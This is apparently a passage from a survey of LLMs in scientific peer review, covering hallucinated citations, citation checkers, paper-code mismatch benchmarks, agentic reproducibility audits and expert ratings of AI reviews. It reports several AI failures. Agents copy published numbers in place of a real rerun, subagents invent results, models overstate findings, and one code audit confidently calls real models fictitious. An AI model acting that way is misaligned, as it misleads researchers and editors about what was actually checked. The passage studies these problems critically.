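Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references that they couldn't match to any record, and attributed the rise above the level before language models to hallucination. They didn't confirm individual cases. The method accounts for ordinary citation errors as long as their rate stayed constant. They estimate that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 across PubMed Central and three preprint servers (websites where researchers post papers before review).

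In Ansari's analysis of NeurIPS, 92% of affected papers had only one or two bad references. A single invented reference therefore doesn't suggest that the whole paper is fabricated, or even that its author used a model to write it. Ansari traced one reference to an earlier preprint, and Sakai and colleagues point out that authors can pick up false entries from Google Scholar or reference managers.

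The damage an invented citation does depends on its role in the paper. In the introduction to an experimental paper, it may accompany a statement that everybody accepts, but in a review article the cited studies are the evidence. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* proposes treating some invented citations as misconduct when they function as data. Topaz and colleagues found that review articles had a 57% higher fabrication rate than other papers.

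### A missing check by mostly human reviewers

The audits show that a paper can pass peer review without anybody checking its references. They can't show that LLM reviewers reward invented citations, because people wrote most of the reviews of the audited papers. Language models seem to have written many of the reviews at ICLR 2026, but nobody has reported whether the papers with bad references had more LLM-written reviews.

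These findings also do not show that invented references help a paper. Of the 50 ICLR submissions that GPTZero reported, two had average review scores of 8 out of 10 before the report, but 45 averaged 4.5 or less. On the preprint server arXiv, papers that moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of hallucinated references of those they accepted, although auditing references is not the moderators' job. Papers with bad references seem to have other faults too, and a reviewer may reject them for those.

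Moderation and peer review let most invented references through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of those submitted to arXiv pass moderation. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints to their published versions, where 85% of the hallucinated references remained. ACL reviewers did better in 2026, identifying many non-existent references, which led to desk rejections. But the organisers then ran an automated check on the accepted papers, had people confirm the results, and rejected more than 100 further papers with such references.

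The tests that did use LLM reviewers don't show how bad citations affect the score. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* recorded only whether the models noticed misquoted citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the fabricated protein paper, but that paper had too many other faults to show whether its irrelevant references affected the decision. A direct test would have an LLM reviewer score the same paper with its original references, with invented ones, and with real but irrelevant ones, repeating each review enough times to average out the noise. If the scores stayed the same, the reviewer would be ignoring the references. If invented references attributed to famous authors raised the scores, the reviewer would be rewarding the appearance of support.

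### How citation checkers work

Software can do most of the citation checking that reviewers skip. The tool used by Xu and colleagues splits each reference into title, authors, venue and year, then searches for the title in a computer-science database and Google Scholar. If it finds nothing, it searches the web. If that fails too, a language model extracts the title again, in case the software misread the PDF.

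The checker then has to decide whether a record it found is the same work. Sakai and colleagues use this measure of similarity:

similarity = 1 − *d*/*L*

Here *d* is the number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other, and *L* is the length of the longer title. Both teams set the threshold at 0.9, so a 60-character title can differ by up to about six characters. This allows for a typing error or a broken hyphen, but it can also let through an invented title that differs from a real one by a short word.

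A matching title does not show that the rest of a reference is correct. The references that GPTZero listed for the two ICLR submissions rated 8 had the titles of real papers but the wrong authors, so a checker that compares only titles would have accepted them.

A failed database search is also weak evidence that a work doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues' first search left 4.9% of references unmatched. Most of these were non-academic sources such as websites, or titles that the software had extracted badly. After a language model removed the non-academic sources and corrected titles, the unmatched share fell to 1.54%, and the researchers still had to search Google Scholar for the rest.

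A language model can also judge a reference directly, from memory or with searches. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compares these approaches on a benchmark of 2,526 references. The genuine references come mostly from machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The bad ones cover 14 types of error, including fake DOIs, swapped author lists and entirely invented papers. The table shows results for some of the checkers on one part of the benchmark, which has 1,119 references.

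| Checker | Bad references flagged | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 91% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, from memory | 77% | 23% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91% | 70% |
| Lookup software, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99% | 4% |

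With search, GPT-5.1 caught more bad references but also flagged more genuine ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. The combination in the last row avoids this by using software for the clear cases and a model only for the uncertain ones. Kim and colleagues developed that software alongside the benchmark, so they treat its result as an upper limit and leave it out of the ranking.

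The results from memory are also the best indication of what a text-only reviewer could notice. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised nine in ten bad references without looking anything up, so a strong model has much of the necessary knowledge, at least for well-known conferences. But it judged one reference at a time and had no other task. A model writing a review may never consider the reference list, much as GPT-4.1 stopped flagging fabricated papers once it also had to review them. Most of the models also flagged too many papers published after their training ended, and a new submission is likely to cite many such recent papers.

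The ranking of citation checkers depends on what counts as a hallucination. Citing a real paper but naming the wrong conference is an error, though perhaps only a careless one. When Kim and colleagues rescored the types of error that involve real works, a different checker came first. Conferences haven't agreed on a definition, so two conferences could run the same software and reject different papers.

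### What a small false-alarm rate does to a conference

A false-alarm rate that looks harmless for one reference becomes a problem over a whole reference list. Suppose that a checker wrongly flags 1% of genuine references, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that a paper with 50 genuine references gets at least one flag is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

At a conference the size of ICLR 2026, the checker would produce about 9,800 false flags across about 7,700 papers, even if no author had invented a citation. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to review 2,530 flags.

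Real mistakes are not quite independent, because a paper that cites many obscure or foreign works will get several flags. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged 0.55% of all references. With about 42 references per paper, the formula predicts that 21% of papers would have at least one flag, but the actual share was 16.5%. The formula therefore overstates the number of affected papers, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

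Even the best combination in *HALLMARK* has a false-alarm rate of 3.7%. By the same formula, it would flag at least one reference in 85% of clean papers with 50 references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.39% of references on arXiv were hallucinated in August 2025. At that rate, if the combination caught 99% of hallucinated references, only about one flag in ten would be correct.

Checkers that compare only titles can raise far fewer false alarms. Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 of their 2,530 flags, leaving 1,791 false alarms among 2.2 million references, or fewer than one in a thousand. Still, 71% of the flags were wrong, because invented references were even rarer than false alarms. The trade-off for the low rate is that a title-only checker ignores wrong authors, venues and dates.

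Papers with more flags are more likely to contain an invented reference. Sakai and colleagues confirmed at least one in 77% of the papers with four or more flags, but in only 5% of those with a single flag. However, two thirds of the papers with confirmed cases had only one or two flags, so a conference would miss most of these papers if it investigated only those with the most flags.

ICLR used a process like this in 2026. Its software extracted the references from each submission and compared them with several databases and a web search. The organisers describe the false-positive rate as significant. For example, the software would flag a real paper with a non-English title if the authors had translated the title into English. Area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee a group of papers, looked at the flags first, then the programme chairs checked all flagged references by hand. At least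 three people reviewed each flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected the papers with confirmed cases and gave authors a way to appeal.

The computing is cheap. Russinovich and colleagues' checker cost about four cents per paper in one scan of a whole conference, and at that rate checking all ICLR submissions would cost less than $800. Nearly all of the burden is the time people spend on flagged citations, which grows with the number of false flags. Authors could save much of that time by running a checker before they submit, since they can usually explain at once that a flagged title is a translation.

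Sakai and colleagues argue that an invented reference alone should not lead to an immediate penalty, because the author may have copied it in good faith. ACL's organisers still reject papers for invented references, because they hold authors responsible for checking what they cite. Under either policy, an author whose real reference is wrongly flagged as invented can correct the error by producing the cited paper.

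### Whether the cited work supports the sentence

A reference list can be useless as evidence even if every entry is real and correct, because authors who accept references from a language model may not have read the works. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with invented references, the real references favoured prominent authors more than the reference lists of similar papers did. This suggests that a model had chosen some of the real references too.

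*HALLMARK* covers only whether a reference is genuine and accurate. Checking whether it supports the claim is harder, because the reviewer has to work out which part of the sentence the citation is meant to back, obtain the full text, find the relevant passage and decide whether it establishes the claim as worded. Partial support is especially hard to judge. For example, an author might write that a method "improves translation" and cite a real study that tested it only from French to English. The study is relevant and its result is positive, but it does not show that the method improves translation in general.

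*Auditing AI peer reviewers* uses planted misquotations, the closest test within paper reviewing of whether models catch citations that do not support the claim. In astrophysics, even the system built to retrieve and read the cited papers missed more than half of the misquotations. A model with access to the source still has to detect that the source and the sentence citing it disagree.

Models that judge citations outside peer review have a similar weakness. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites work by Qian and colleagues in which such judges accepted claims that the cited passage didn't support. The paper's own experiment tests citations to real documents that have since been replaced by newer ones. It uses internet technical standards, which have an official record of replacements. Each judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents and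 had to decide whether an answer citing the old one was correct.

Shah and colleagues then added a line from a record of replacements they had deliberately left incomplete. In 24 cases, the line wrongly listed the old document as still in force. The table shows how many of those errors each judge caught.

| Judge | With the texts alone | With the misleading line added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
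| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

All four judges did worse when a database entry contradicted the evidence they had been given. Warning them that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches they had lost, except for Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. The judges also seemed to treat very similar titles as a sign that one document had replaced the other.

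This is a narrow task, and the judges saw only abstracts, so the numbers don't carry over to scientific papers. The result is still a reason for caution about reviewers that combine several checks. Suppose lookup software marks a reference as "found" and passes it to a language model to judge whether the work supports the claim. The label may make the model more likely to approve the citation, although it only shows that the paper exists. A safer design would leave the label out of the model's input and require the model to quote the passage it relies on, so that a person can compare that passage with the citing sentence without reading the whole paper.

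## Checking claims against code and data

A reviewer can look up a cited work to see whether earlier research supports a sentence, but needs the paper's code, data and logs to check whether its own experiments support it. The reviewer can then compare the code with the described method, compare the logs with the reported numbers, rerun the experiment, or run a new test of the conclusion. Each of these checks usually takes more work than the one before if a model does the reading, although a person may need longer to read a large code repository than a few logs.

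### Four checks on one result

In the invented document-sorting example, the new method beat its baseline by 0.4 points, with three runs of each. The authors claimed that this was a clear improvement and valuable for document understanding.

| Check | An unsupported claim it would catch | An unsupported claim it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the code with the method section | "Both systems had the same training time", if the script trains the new method for twice as long | A made-up standard deviation of 0.05, because the code can be correct while the table is false |
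| Compare the logs with the reported numbers | The standard deviation of 0.05, because the logged scores give 0.5 | "We report every run", if the authors ran the method ten times and submitted three logs |
| Rerun the experiment | A large gain that the authors invented, along with its logs | "The method improves document understanding", because the rerun repeats the same narrow task |
| Run a new test | "The method improves document understanding", if it fails on other tasks with documents | "Our experiments show a gain", if nobody ran them but the method happens to work |

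A new test can establish that a conclusion is true, but not that the authors had evidence for it.

Reruns also often fail to reveal that a team reported only its best runs. Suppose the new method is no better than the baseline and the team kept the best three of ten runs. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the best three of ten average about 0.53 points above the true mean, which is more than the reported gain. If a reviewer then runs each system three times, the standard error of the difference is again 0.41 points, so the result will often be consistent with both a gain of 0.4 and no gain. To detect a gain of half a point four times out of five, the reviewer would need roughly 16 runs of each system. A conference could do that many runs for a small document sorter, but not for a large language model.

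### Finding mismatches between paper and code

*SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested how well language models compare papers with their code. It counted a mismatch only if it changed the scientific method, which excluded ordinary bugs and user-adjustable settings. One of the papers defines a model's confidence on a question as the share of its sampled answers that are correct. The code takes the maximum instead, so a single correct answer gives full confidence. The paper's formula looks sensible to someone who hasn't read the code.

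The benchmark has 635 mismatches between papers and their code. Of these, 92 are real cases from published attempts to reproduce papers and from complaints on GitHub. GPT-5 created the other 543 by altering code. Each of 22 models received a paper with its code and listed the mismatches it found, and another model judged whether the list included the known one. The table shows some of the stronger results.

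| Model | Real mismatches found | Inserted mismatches found | Real mismatches found without the paper | Share of reports that were correct, in 20 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 56.4% | 25.0% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 64.3% | 23.9% | 70.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.4% | 47.1% | 17.4% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 70.0% | 29.3% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% | 48.4% | 18.5% | 85.7% |
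| GPT-5 Codex | 27.2% | 48.6% | 12.0% | 79.1% |

With 92 real cases, each rate in the first column has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so the order of the top five is unreliable. GPT-5's 70% is probably too high because GPT-5 wrote the mismatches it had to find. The newest model in the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, dates from February 2026, and the test included no Claude model.

The rates for real cases may also be somewhat too high. People had accepted 124 candidates as genuine, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each one against the paper and code, and only 92 made it into the benchmark. This check may have removed some mismatches that neither model could follow.

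To check for false alarms, the researchers read 224 reports in which three models described a mismatch that wasn't on the known list. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 48 of 51 cases, GPT-5 in 60 of 70 and GPT-OSS 20B in 69 of 103. The researchers added the confirmed mismatches to the list, and the last column of the table uses this enlarged list. That column may be unfair to the other models, because a mismatch that only they correctly reported can count as a false alarm.

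This precision may be high partly because there were many mismatches to find: the 20 papers contained 129, more than six each. The benchmark includes no papers whose code is known to match, so it can't measure how often a model would falsely report a mismatch in such a paper.

Models had most trouble with steps that are in the code but not in the paper. Counting real and inserted cases together, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 63% of the steps missing from the code but only 42% of those missing from the paper. Baumgärtner and Gurevych explain that a paper lists what the code must contain, while code contains many details that a paper may properly leave out. These omissions matter a great deal for persuasive papers, because a paper can attribute a gain to an impressive-looking theory when an undocumented trick produced it. To catch this, the model has to recognise one important line among thousands of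 routine ones.

The models also relied on more than comparing the paper with the code. Without the paper, the eight best models still found about half as many of the real cases, with their average detection rate falling from 39.9% to 20.8%. Repositories often include a summary of the paper, and a model may remember a published paper from training. Neither helps much with a new, anonymous submission whose repository has no summary. Most of the leading models did worst on papers from 2025, the most recent in the test.

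A reported mismatch is therefore a good reason to ask the authors about it, but a report that lists no mismatches is weak evidence that the code matches the paper. The question should be open-ended, since authors often simplify a description for readability or update the code after writing the paper.

### An automated audit of the BadScientist code

Agents4Science 2025 was a conference for papers with AI agents as first authors. One of its automated code audits covered *BadScientist*, the study in which LLM reviewers accepted many fabricated papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, read the submitted repository and rated it high risk. The published audit describes no attempt to run the code.

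The code revealed problems and strengths that a reviewer with only the text could not have checked. The results folder contained only a note pointing to an anonymous website. The submission left out the fabricated papers, the reviews and the logs, as well as any scripts for calculating the acceptance rates, thresholds or detection rates, so nobody could recompute the percentages from the submission alone. However, the instructions for the five presentation strategies matched the paper's descriptions, and the programs that wrote and reviewed the papers looked complete, with no hard-coded results. The code also had a language model write the reference lists, with the connection to a literature database switched off.

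The auditor also made a serious mistake. It claimed that GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 were not real OpenAI models "as of January 2025", and rated this finding critical. The audit is dated 14 October 2025, GPT-5 had come out in August, and a web search would have shown that the models were real. Claude Code apparently relied on its training data, like the citation checkers that flag papers published after their training ended. It inferred that the experiments might have used private systems that nobody else could access, and it advised reviewers to ask whether the model names were typos.

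Other parts of the rating are debatable. The audit calls verification impossible because the results were on an outside website, but it does not report what the website contained. It also states that those results probably came from this code. Its red flags include the instructions for fabricating papers and the use of synthetic data, even though it notes that fabrication was the purpose of the study. The high-risk label combines a real gap in the submission with a factual error and some features of the study's design, and an organiser who saw only the label could not separate them.

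It is unknown how typical this audit was. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 253 complete submissions, the LLM reviews and an automated check of references, but gives no results from the code audits. It does report complaints from authors that AI models overstated findings when the evidence was weak. A code audit would catch such an overstatement only if the auditor also compared the claim with the results.

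### Reruns at a conference

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) tested a process that could correct some of these mistakes on 36 papers that the STAI-X 2026 conference had accepted but not yet published. For every experimental table and figure, each paper's authors listed the command that produces it, the expected output and running time, and any limits, such as private data. An AI agent then read the code, ran what it could and drafted requests to the authors. People decided which requests to send. After the authors replied and the agent checked again, people decided whether each problem was solved. An unsolved problem kept a paper out of the proceedings.

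Of 133 checks, 48 succeeded. In 68 of the other 85, the agent judged that the authors didn't need to do anything. A run can fail because it would take longer than the conference's budget allows or because the authors can't share the data, and neither makes the result false. Three of the 48 successful checks still called for a clarification or repair. For example, a script can print the right table from saved numbers without repeating the experiment that produced them.

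After human review, authors received 20 requests about ten papers. The requests concerned missing code, programs that crashed, and differences between code and paper. All 20 were eventually settled, some without full reproduction because an explanation of what the code could and couldn't reproduce was enough.

The authors' explanations make the audit fairer but also give authors another chance to persuade. Dong and colleagues audited the ten papers again with the forms left blank and found that the authors' answers had influenced which code the agent examined and whether it asked for corrections. They also cite an adversarial test of a NeurIPS tool that assesses authors' checklists, in which rewriting the explanations led to more favourable assessments even though the manuscripts had not changed.

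An agent asked to reproduce a paper's results may return the published numbers instead. In SocSci-Repro-Bench, another test that Dong and colleagues cite, agents that had the paper sometimes did this when missing materials made reproduction impossible. An editor would take this for a successful rerun. Withholding the published numbers until the agent has submitted its own would remove the easiest way to copy them. Audits can also wrongly find fault with a paper. In a reproduction project at ICML 2026, organisers withdrew an accusation against a paper after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

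### Working code with an unsound conclusion

A paper can pass the first three checks and still claim more than its experiments show. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then graded the agents' papers.

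The agents did all the engineering, as well as searching the literature, repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. They supplied code for every result, including a single script to reproduce them all. People intervened only to fix a software fault, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. In five cases a subagent, a helper working on part of the task, had invented or misstated a result, but the main agent noticed each time. These false results never reached the papers, so reviewers could find them only in the logs.

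The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One question was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original submission, called this "a huge leap". Checking the code and logs or rerunning the experiments could confirm that these attempts failed, but a few failures don't show that every such signal would fail. A new test could refute the conclusion by finding one signal that works.

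In this case, the problem was also detectable from the text alone. The agent had a second model review only the finished PDF, and it objected that a negative result for six hand-designed statistics did not establish the general claim. These internal reviews never recommended acceptance, but an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the stricter reviewers detected poor work or would have rejected any paper, because both papers were bad.

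The study covered only two papers, though a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol ran into much the same problems. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and already had their own answers to the questions. The papers were also unpersuasive, with clarity ratings of 1 and 2 out of 4. The study therefore can't show that working code makes reviewers too generous, but it does show that a conference can have good reason to reject a paper even after verifying every number in it.

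### Proposals for logs and code-first review

Many papers have no public code to check. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined five large conferences on machine learning and computer vision and found that about 40% to 50% of accepted papers share code, depending on the conference. The share fell at all five in 2025. They propose two checks that don't require authors to release their method's code:

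- Authors would submit the logs that their training software already produces, and reviewers would compare them with the paper.
- A reviewer would run the authors' evaluation script on the saved outputs of their model, to see whether the reported scores come out.

Logs would expose a reported number that didn't come from a run, unless the authors forged them. The script would catch mistakes in calculating or copying a score. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that logs don't rule out the use of test data in training, and that authors can forge the saved outputs. The possibility of forgery is a serious weakness against fabricated papers, because anyone who uses a model to invent a paper can use it to invent the files too. Hicsonmez and colleagues respond that forgery would take more work and be harder to excuse as a mistake. To catch a careful forgery, someone other than the authors would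 have to repeat the experiment from the code and data.

One objection is reviewer workload, which Hicsonmez and colleagues tried to measure. Five experienced reviewers took about 5 minutes to check a short evaluation script and 45 to 60 minutes to check a longer one. At those rates, having one reviewer check each of the 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026 would take between 1,600 and 19,500 hours. Hicsonmez and colleagues had prepared both scripts themselves, so untidy scripts from real submissions would probably take longer.

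*Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) proposes a much larger change, in which reviewers would no longer start from the manuscript. Authors would submit their code, data and baselines with a short list of claims, naming the script and measurement behind each one. An AI system run by the conference would rebuild the software environment, run the experiments, record every failure and repair, and compare the results with the claims. It would then write the summary that reviewers read. Authors could correct the code or the list, which would trigger a new run, but they couldn't edit the summary.

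Chen's hypothetical example is a program that schedules network traffic. The claim that it reduces delays holds only for artificial traffic, so the system limits the claim to that setting. The claim that it maintains throughput when data packets get lost has partial support, because one baseline crashed under the heaviest losses. No script or data supports the claim that it works in real 5G networks, so the system marks that claim as unsupported. In an ordinary paper, a confident sentence about 5G could seem more credible because it appears next to real results.

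The conference's model would also write persuasive text, and it could misread the code or add its own claims. Chen proposes linking every statement to the code and output behind it, letting authors appeal, and leaving decisions to people. But busy reviewers may not open the links. The format also suits research with measurable claims better than theory, where the decisive evidence is usually a proof.

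Large experiments are too expensive for a conference to repeat in full. Chen suggests running smaller versions for most papers and full versions for a sample. A random 5% sample would miss 19 of every 20 fabricated papers, so it would mainly serve as a deterrent. Smaller versions cover more papers but may not test claims about what happens at full scale.

When data are private, Hicsonmez and colleagues would let authors explain why they can't supply the material, and reviewers could give such experiments less weight. Chen would accept partial runs, access in a secure facility, or a run by an independent third party. If a conference grants exemptions freely, anybody with invented results can claim that the data are confidential, but strict limits will exclude honest work that uses medical records or company data.

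Nobody has yet tried Chen's full process at a conference. Chen justifies the plan's caution about AI by citing older benchmarks, in which the best agents scored only about 21% on difficult reproduction tasks. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents have since become far better at reproducing published research. The only evidence for the log proposal is its small timing test. CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, invited authors to upload logs, but mainly to study how much computing they used. Agents have checked code at MLSys 2026 as well as at STAI-X, and for some MLSys papers they read training logs instead of repeating the training.

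The STAI-X audits took place after acceptance, so we can't tell from them whether seeing the findings would have changed reviewers' scores. A conference could test this by having the same LLM reviewer score each paper with and without its audit, using both papers with supported claims and papers with unsupported ones. The test would need to include audits with false findings, since a reviewer that believed the audit of *BadScientist* would have marked the paper down for using GPT-5.

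## How AI reviews of real papers compare with expert judgment

Tests that use planted flaws or invented papers check LLM reviewers against answers the experimenters already know. Most of what a reviewer writes about a real paper can't be checked this way, so someone who knows the field has to read an AI review to judge whether it is any good.

### Rating criticisms one at a time

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences. Of these papers, 73 appeared in *Nature Communications* and the rest in *Nature* and its other sister journals. The journals had released the original reviews, and the papers' authors had posted the version those reviewers read, so the human reviewers and the models judged the same manuscript.

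The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. All three could open supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web, with the publishers' sites blocked. Each wrote at most five criticisms per paper and backed them with quotations. For comparison, Kim and colleagues split the first-round reports of up to three human reviewers per paper into individual criticisms.

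A scientist from the paper's subfield first decided whether the main point of a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If so, the scientist rated the criticism's significance from 0 to 2. If that rating was at least 1, the scientist also judged whether the evidence for the criticism was sufficient. A criticism counted as fully positive if it got the best rating on all three measures. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewers of each paper.

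| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 had a larger share of fully positive criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, by about 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 20). The other two models did not differ significantly from the best human on this measure, and all three had a larger share than the worst human. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI reviews can be worth reading. But all three models were wrong more often than the best human, with GPT-5.2 having an error rate of 13.8%, compared with 7.7% for the best human.

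Two scientists independently rated the criticisms of 27 papers. They agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on significance only 60%, and GPT-5.2's lead comes mainly from significance. Random disagreement can't easily explain the lead, because it tends to hide real differences rather than create them. But a bias shared by the raters could have increased or reduced the lead, because the rating sheets showed which reviews came from an AI.

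### Five selected points against a full report

The comparison of shares also favours the models because they were told to report only significant problems, five at most, in order of importance. Human reviewers had no such limit and wrote 8.8 criticisms on average, including remarks about typos and style that cannot count as fully positive. Averaging by paper doesn't remove this difference, because a reviewer who submits only their five best points will usually have a higher share of good ones than a reviewer who also lists minor ones. Kim and colleagues argue that it does, and they call the cap a stricter bar for the AI.

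Over 109 assessments, however, the top-rated humans made 544 fully positive criticisms in total and GPT-5.2 made 259, or about 5.0 and 2.4 per assessment. An author would therefore have learned about twice as much from the best human report, but would have had to read more minor remarks. It would be fairer to compare GPT-5.2's list with each human's five most important points.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much the reviews overlapped, using GPT-5.4 to decide whether two criticisms made the same point. About 26% of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and experts judged 82% of these correct. But the three AI reviewers together made only 59% of the human criticisms that experts had rated fully positive.

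Adding more AI reviewers would help less than adding more human reviewers, because AI reviewers repeat each other more often. When Kim and colleagues compared criticisms from two different AI reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

All 82 papers were eventually published, so the sample contains few whose main claims failed under review, and the models gave no scores. The study can therefore show that AI criticisms are often good, but not whether an AI reviewer would have recommended the right papers.

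### What the scientists praised and faulted

The scientists also left written comments. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments on weaknesses of the AI reviewers into 16 categories, and 132 comments on strengths into six. These are the most frequent:

| Weakness | Comments | Strength | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring what the field accepts as normal | 54 | Checking statistics and methods | 45 |
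| Excessive or out-of-scope demands | 46 | Reading the submitted code | 28 |
| Calling something missing that is in the paper | 37 | Technical depth in the subfield | 27 |
| Repeating the other AI reviewers | 28 | Noticing inconsistencies between sections | 15 |
| Vague or long-winded criticism | 24 | | |

None of these five weaknesses involves accepting an author's claim unchecked. The first two are closer to the opposite fault. In the third, the reviewer makes an unchecked claim of its own. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, complained that a paper on air quality in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models. The paper described the correction, with an equation, in lines 489 to 496. Kim and colleagues suggest that the agents lose such details when they summarise earlier reading to save space.

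Scientists rated only the criticisms that reviewers made, so it is hard to tell from the ratings when a reviewer believed a false claim and therefore didn't criticize it. The best indirect measure is the 41% of good human criticisms that none of the models made, though some of those concern missing experiments or unclear writing rather than claims that needed checking.

Some of the comments on field norms can also be read in the models' favour. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper didn't document its simulations and fitted parameters well enough for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The expert agreed that the information was missing but called the objection irrelevant, because the collaboration at CERN keeps such material internally. The criticism was out of place as a demand for revision, but it was accurate, since a reader outside CERN can't reproduce the result from the paper.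 A specialist used to the practice may no longer notice this.

### Reading the code

Of the 82 papers, 74% came with source code. Experts made 28 comments on code reading, but some may concern the same paper, so they don't amount to 28 papers with faulty code.

One of them concerns a paper that used a neural network to approximate the wavefunction of the electrons in a solid, the function that describes their joint quantum state. The network's output goes into determinants, which give the wavefunction the symmetry that electrons require. GPT-5.2 compared three descriptions of this step:

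1. The formula in the main text multiplies two determinants, one for electrons with spin up and one for spin down.
2. The algorithm printed in the manuscript multiplies two determinants that look identical.
3. The code offers a choice between a single determinant over all electrons and separate determinants for the two spins.

GPT-5.2 concluded that a reader could not tell which version the paper used. The choice matters because it can change how accurately the network represents the electrons and how stable the training is. No other reviewer, human or AI, had raised this. The expert was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly read code during review because it takes too long.

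A careful reader could have noticed the conflict between the formula and the algorithm from the text alone. The code also showed that both versions were real options, but not that any result was wrong. The right response was to ask the authors about the conflict, which they could answer in a sentence.

An AI reviewer of another paper went further and ran part of the code. The paper's method speeds up simulations of moving molecules by building on a growing set of earlier calculations. When two of these calculations are almost the same, a matrix the method depends on becomes nearly impossible to invert. The code passed this matrix to a standard solver without any safeguard, and the reviewer reported that an extreme case made the solver crash. This is good evidence against the paper's claim that users can treat the method as a black box, but it isn't evidence that any simulation in the paper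 failed.

Automated code audits can also make serious mistakes, and one wrongly reported that GPT-5 was an invented model. But these two cases show how tools can turn a vague suspicion into a specific point that authors can answer.

### The AAAI-26 survey

Unlike the scientists in that study, the people Biswas and colleagues surveyed at AAAI-26 had a stake in the papers. They were authors, reviewers and the senior committee members who oversee the reviewers. Each of the 5,834 responses covered one review, with answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria.

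| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raised points not considered before | +0.61 |
| Suggested improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggested improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Contained technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

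As in the study by Kim and colleagues, the AI reviews found more problems and were wrong more often. Among the committee members, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

The sizes of the differences are less reliable than their directions, because different people rated the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors may well resent a human review that gave their paper a low rating and be kinder to an AI review that gave no rating. Biswas and colleagues found larger differences among authors than among committee members, which fits this explanation. Participation was also voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

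Nobody checked whether the technical errors that respondents credited to the AI were real. Authors have little reason to invent errors in their own work, so their answers deserve some weight. But an author can recognise a mistake only after somebody points it out, so the survey misses unsupported claims that both the AI and human reviewers believed.

### Predicting acceptance at ICLR 2026

Baumann and colleagues found a less favourable result in reviews that people submitted at ICLR 2026. They took the 8,015 papers with at least one review that a detector had classified as fully AI-generated and at least one other review, which they counted as human. They then tested how well the average score from each kind of review predicted the conference's decision.

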